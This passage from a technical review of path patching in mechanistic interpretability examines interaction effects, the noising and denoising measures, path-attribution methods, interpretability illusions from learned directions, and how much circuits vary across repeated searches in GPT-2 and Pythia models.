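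They also proved that the interaction is the change in the component's output, multiplied by the change in the bypass and by the average curvature of everything downstream. In the two-layer example, f₀'s output changes by 2, the skip connection changes by 1, and the second derivative of z² is 2, which gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The interaction is zero if the change of input does not affect both the component and the bypass, or if their effects on the output add, as in a linear network. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, which are small transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test interpretability methods, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair. A method that performs well on Tracr models may therefore be untested on the interactions found in trained networks.

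In GPT-2 small, the interactions on the indirect object task were large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual sentence, and measured effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
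| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign between the two. For heads 8.6 and 5.5, nearly all of the noising effect is interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the low denoising effects of the induction heads to the counterfactual sentences, which contain no repeated name for a repetition-detecting mechanism to detect.

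They call the denoising effect "pure" because it blocks the change in input from travelling through the bypass. But the bypass still carries the counterfactual value, and the result depends on that value. If the counterfactual input in the two-layer example were −1 instead of 0, the path through f₀ and then f₁ would still have a noising effect of 8, but its denoising effect would be −8. Denoising therefore comes no closer than noising to measuring an effect that belongs to the path alone.

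Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.509. It rose to 0.919 when the counterfactual sentences only swapped the two names, as the theory predicts for more similar inputs. However, choosing similar inputs has a drawback, because noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

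Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their counterfactual values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The discrepancy arises because the effect of replacing the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when it was, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced.

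These experiments all patched components, so applying their results to paths requires an inference. The algebra is the same for any set of paths. There are again four outputs, depending on whether the set and the rest of the network receive r or c, and the noising and denoising effects differ by the same combination of the four. That gap may differ in size for paths, however. Much of the gap for head 9.9 may arise because later heads react to its output. Wang and colleagues froze those heads when they measured its direct effect on the logits, which would remove that source of interaction and leave only the MLPs and the final rescaling. Interaction is a greater concern for paths into a head's query, because the head multiplies its query by its keys, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

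The induction study contains a hint of this at the level of paths. The textbook claims about the value, query and key left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the effect unexplained when tested separately, a total of about 134%, but 71.8% when tested together. Since the study measured absolute changes in loss, some of this difference could also come from changes in opposite directions cancelling out.

### Following one full path

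Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) object in *IPE* ("Isolating Path Effects") that path patching usually changes several paths at once. Their alternative follows the change along one path from the input to the logits. At each component, they compute how the output would differ if only the input from the previous component on the path had changed, and they pass this difference only to the next component on the path. In the two-layer example, switching the input from 1 to 0 changes f₀'s output by −2. This lowers the input of f₁ from 3 to 1 and its output from 9 to 1, so the final output falls by 8.

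That is the noising effect that path patching already gave. The objection applies to the sender-receiver procedure of Wang and colleagues and to automated searches over edges, but the formalism of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can already single out one full path, as in the two-layer example. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that this version of path patching "aligns with our theoretical definition". Following a single path also doesn't remove interactions from the measured effect, since the 8 still includes the 4 that depends on the skip connection.

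IPE adds an automatic search that starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. On the indirect object task, it recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. On a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, where 0 is ideal, IPE's counterfactual version scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small, among the best results. For the larger model Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.57 on the same task, compared with 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.01 for the best method. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges for a model with so many more layers.

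Cancellation and interaction could both cause errors in such a search. The search assumes that a complete path has no larger effect than the partial path it extends. If two strong continuations of a partial path cancel, the partial path may look negligible, and the search will then drop both continuations. Brunello and colleagues also score each edge by summing the scores of all the paths through it, which can count an interaction several times, as in the noising column of the first table.

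### Dividing the interaction between paths

Some methods give each path a share of the interaction so that the scores add up to the total effect. One method switches the paths in a fixed order and credits each with the change it causes at its turn. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* defines its four effects this way. The shares depend on the order. In the two-layer example, switching x₃ first credits x₃ with 8 and x₂ with 1, while switching x₂ first credits x₃ with 4 and x₂ with 5. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages over all orders and gives x₃ 6 and x₂ 3. For k paths, this can require measuring each path's effect in 2ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, which is infeasible for a network with millions of paths.

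Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, avoid the enumeration by using gradients. They move the input gradually from the counterfactual to the reference value. At each step, they multiply the derivatives along a path's edges, and they integrate the products over the whole journey:

contribution = (r − c) × ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path) dα

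Here α runs from 0 at the counterfactual input to 1 at the reference input. In the example, the input of f₁ at step α is 3α, so the slope of f₁ is 6α. The slope of f₀ is always 2. The product of the two slopes is 12α, and its integral is 6, the same as the Shapley value. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum to the total effect, and the contribution of any component or circuit is the sum over its paths.

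Liu and colleagues compared their measure with path patching on a toy network that computes a + b − ab, with a counterfactual input of zero. The product ab depends on two paths. Noising assigns −ab to each path, denoising assigns 0, and both the Shapley value and their measure assign −ab/2. All four agree on linear networks, but in general they can all differ. If f₁ in the two-layer example cubed its input instead of squaring it, the Shapley value of the path through f₀ and f₁ would be 17, while the gradient method would assign it 18.

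In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, one experiment measured the patching effects of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron in 3,001 contexts. The paths' gradient-based contributions stayed close to their patching effects, and the differences between the two were much smaller than the amount by which the patching effects often varied between contexts. The same neuron is a real case of cancellation. It is active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative paths downstream of it nearly cancel, and a single score for the whole neuron would hide both kinds of path.

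Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models. Applying it to text would also require passing through blends of two prompts' embeddings, which correspond to no actual sentence. Even where the method works well, the split is a convention, because the network contains a term that depends on both paths and nothing in the network determines that each should get half. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe their score as a representative statistic of a path's effects across contexts.

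### Why whole sets are easier to test

Testing a whole hypothesis does not require dividing the effect among individual paths. Suppose the hypothesis in the two-layer example is that only the two paths through f₁ are important. Both keep the reference input, so their interaction of 4 stays intact. The output is 9 instead of 12, and the unexplained effect of 3 comes entirely from the two paths outside the hypothesis. This result is the same whether the important paths are credited with 8 and 1, 4 and 5, or 6 and 3.

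If the hypothesis includes only the path through f₀ and then f₁, the interaction is between a path inside the hypothesis and one outside it. The output drops to 4, and the unexplained effect of 8 includes the lost interaction. This loss should count against the hypothesis, because under the hypothesis, replacing the reference input with the counterfactual input everywhere else should not change the result. A score for a single path doesn't test a comparable prediction, so the choice of context determines its value.

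Tests of sets still depend on context, but the hypothesis specifies that context. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether the model needs the 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit while the circuit is working, and measured a drop of 1.44 when those heads were replaced. The gain of 1.08 without the circuit is consistent with that result, but it shows that 1.44 is not a fixed contribution of the 118 heads.

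## When does a path-patching result count as evidence of a mechanism?

A circuit hypothesis passes a path-patching test if the output hardly changes when every path outside the hypothesis receives the counterfactual input. A pass means that the chosen paths suffice to produce the output, on average, on the tested inputs. The model may still use other paths that have the same effect, and the test does not show what any of the paths compute.

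### Sufficient but incomplete circuits

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the difference between sufficiency and completeness with a majority vote among identical components. Suppose five components all vote yes on the reference input and no on the counterfactual input. If a hypothesis includes only three of them as important, the other two switch to no, but yes still wins three to two, so the unexplained effect is zero. The same is true for all ten sets of three components, all five sets of four, and the full set. A hypothesis that includes only two components explains 0% of the effect, because no wins.

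Sixteen hypotheses therefore score 100%, and fifteen of them omit part of the mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the hypothesis with fewer paths when scores are equal, so here they would choose an incomplete one. They describe a more realistic version in which several correlated heuristics feed into a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. The heuristics with most of the weight push the function near its limit on their own, so including the others barely improves the score.

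The completeness test from the indirect object study can expose such omissions. Switching one of the circuit's three voters to no leaves the circuit with two yes votes and the full model with four, so only the circuit changes its answer. However, the test works only if the researcher tries a set of removals that makes the circuit and the model behave differently.

A good score can also hide errors that cancel across inputs. Suppose patching raises the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. The average loss stays the same, although the patched model behaves differently on every input. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives an error of 0.5.

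Comparing average losses can remove effects that the hypothesis isn't meant to explain. For example, a model asked which of two animals is bigger may also favour the more common word. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" makes this preference help on one version and hurt on the other, so its effect cancels out. But real failures of the hypothesis can cancel in the same way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the faithfulness score in the indirect object study has this weakness, since it compares two averages. They recommend measures such as the average KL divergence, which counts every deviation. Absolute differences in loss prevent cancellation between inputs, but they don't capture shifts of probability among the wrong tokens.

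Components that reduce performance cause a related problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can match the full model by including half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. For example, the 13-head circuit for indirect objects omitted the negative heads but was still more faithful than the 26-head one. KL divergence would penalise the omission, but it also measures changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem unsolved.

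### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such problems to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Similarly, a search that patches one component at a time will miss both causes when they are redundant.

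Backup heads are a different case, in which one cause keeps another from having its effect. Researchers can find backup heads by removing the causes they already know and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did. With simultaneous causes, researchers have no known cause to remove first.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend denoising as well as noising, and Mueller agrees, because denoising reveals the inputs to an OR gate. But neither method reveals the five voters if it patches them one at a time. Noising one voter leaves four yes votes, and denoising one produces a single yes vote against four noes, so the outcome doesn't change. Changing it requires patching at least three voters together. Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, with greedy methods as a compromise because there are too many sets to test. Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strict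 simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of parallel components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Mueller also argues that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, if component A affects B and B affects the output, A may still have no effect on the output. Dependence does carry over if every path from A to the output runs through B and A can put B into any of its possible states. Individual heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions, because many routes bypass them.

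Mueller therefore advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about that one connection. In the indirect object study, the steps of the backward search together make it plausible that a chain runs from the previous token heads to the name movers, but they do not show that a signal travels the whole way along it. A direct test would have to patch the complete path.

Requiring every component to affect the final output can also exclude features that help explain how a model builds a concept. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature for succession with no incoming connections. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found features earlier in the model that the output-based search had left out. These progress from features that respond to particular numbers,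 to features that respond to sequences of numbers, and then to features that respond to increasing sequences.

### The counterfactual input sets the question

The experiment with the prompts "The organization estimates that [N]-" shows how much a result depends on the comparison. Besides altering the input to head 5.6 of GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues altered the input to head 6.1 and to all heads together:

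| Altered heads | Numerical completions with noise | Numerical completions with another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

When the counterfactual is another number, the heads appear to have no influence on whether a number follows, but they still strongly influence which number follows. Altering all the heads this way produced a KL divergence of 3.1 from the original predictions, more than the 2.3 that noise produced. Most of this influence runs through a few heads. A hypothesis that included only paths through two of the 144 heads, 8.8 and 9.1, recovered 72.8% of the loss, and one with eight heads recovered 98.0%.

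Noise also creates inputs unlike those the network normally processes, so some of its effects may come from the disruption itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect a similar prompt to keep the internal values more realistic. But they concede that nobody can say which experiment better represents the true mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts with small differences to explore a model and prompts with broader differences to confirm a circuit, so that the tests vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. If the tests hold some of it fixed, a hypothesis can pass even if it omits a whole stage of the computation.

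### Where a computation runs and what it computes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a localisation method, meaning it identifies which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. The score does not depend on what function a researcher attributes to those parts, such as parroting to head 1.5.

Causal scrubbing can also test claims about function, in which case the hypothesis specifies which inputs a component treats as equivalent. If a head only registers whether a token is a number, replacing one number with another should not affect what the head contributes. The researcher makes such replacements even along the important paths and checks whether the output stays the same. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis includes no claim about equivalent inputs, so the important paths keep the reference input.

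Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Path patching can show that the important routes run from "Nobel" through the head to the neuron and from "Peace" directly to the neuron. To test what each route carries, the researcher patches the route through the head with activations from another phrase that begins with "Nobel", and the direct route with activations from another phrase that ends with "Peace". If the model still predicts "Prize", each route needs to carry only the word the hypothesis assigns to it.

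The experiment on head 5.6 comes close to such a test, because the substituted prompt kept the property that the head supposedly detects. The share of numerical completions hardly changed, as the hypothesis predicts. The full distribution changed slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.011, compared with 0.025 for noise, so the head may also carry some information about the number itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues see path patching as a complement to detailed mechanistic analysis. Path patching cannot prove a hypothesis, because that would require testing every possible input. It can also fail to reject a false one, for example if the sample misses rare inputs on which the hypothesis does badly.

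### Patching learned directions

Claims about function often concern a single feature, such as which of two names comes first, and a network may represent that feature as one direction in a component's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which substituting the value from another input makes the model behave as if the feature had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find such a direction even if the network does not use it to represent the feature.

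They illustrate the problem with a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1, so its output is x. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the input to the output. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches from 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for input 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged, because the variation in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

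Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal about name position in the layer 8 MLP, which had seemed unimportant in the original circuit analysis. They scored each patch by the percentage it lowered the logit difference, so at 100% the model would favor neither name. Patching the MLP's entire hidden state scored −8%, which means it slightly favored the right answer. Patching a single learned direction within that state scored 46.7%, but only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching the whole state scored 123.6% and patching a learned direction scored 140.7%. Further tests supported the claim that later heads use that direction.

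Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations. They also argue that the test for illusions can misclassify a faithful direction as illusory. Patching the third unit of the toy network changes the output from 1 to 5. If they first remove the part of that unit's direction that lies in the null space of the output weights, the output reaches only 1.8.

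This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Patching the full subspace it spans, as Makelov and colleagues' test requires, again gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction also passes this test, because the toy network's output weights respond to only one direction. The toy network can therefore show how a patch misleads, but not that the test identifies misleading patches.

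The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the 46.7%. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of this size important because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and three such shifts together would reverse the answer. The two groups' measurements agree closely, however. In Wu and colleagues' replication, the learned direction changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

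Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole MLP state scores −8% and one direction in it scores 46.7%, the rest must score about −55%. Training that rewards larger effects favours directions whose influence the rest of the state normally counteracts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they learned a direction in the last state before the output. Patching it changed the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as switching the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of switching the input removed most of the excess.

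Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger learned effect is not in itself stronger evidence, and they use the effect of patching the whole state as a reference. Ordinary path patching replaces whole values and trains nothing, so training cannot inflate its effect. The problem arises when a researcher uses a learned direction to establish what a path carries.

### Different circuits that pass the same test

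If several sets of paths suffice, a search may find a different one each time. An algorithm that pruned the five voters one by one would discard the first two it examined and keep the other three. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this happens in trained language models, using a token-copying task. Each prompt contained five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the target. The study used ACDC, which removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output.

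They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. In each condition, they ran the search on three separate samples of prompts. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. The table gives the overlap between circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The last column shows how much edges found in only one condition helped in the others, as a percentage of their benefit in their own condition.

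| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same word-frequency band. Even so, across the five models, circuits performed about as well on test prompts from another sample of their band as on prompts from their own sample. Circuits differed slightly more between bands than within them, but this is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, because the edges that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much with the others.

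Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. The overlap between circuits for the two rules was 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A replication on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits that worked almost equally well across bands.

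These results weaken claims about exact edges more than claims about the general mechanism. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five conditions included most of the textbook induction mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to noise in the search and to multiple sufficient circuits. They leave open whether the models also contain independent pathways. Testing that would require removing several circuits and observing the effects.

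The apparent quality of a circuit also depends on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores change with the details of the removal procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues later measured one such effect by testing the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models when they kept only those edges, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same components. The difference was largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.85. Keeping whole components, as the indirect object study did, can therefore greatly inflate a score.

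The result also depends on the values given to the edges left out of the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges specific to one condition to the common edges raised accuracy by 0.756 when the left-out edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, by 0.141 when they carried average values, and by 0.004 when they carried zeros. Zeros disrupted the larger models so severely that almost no circuit could perform the task.
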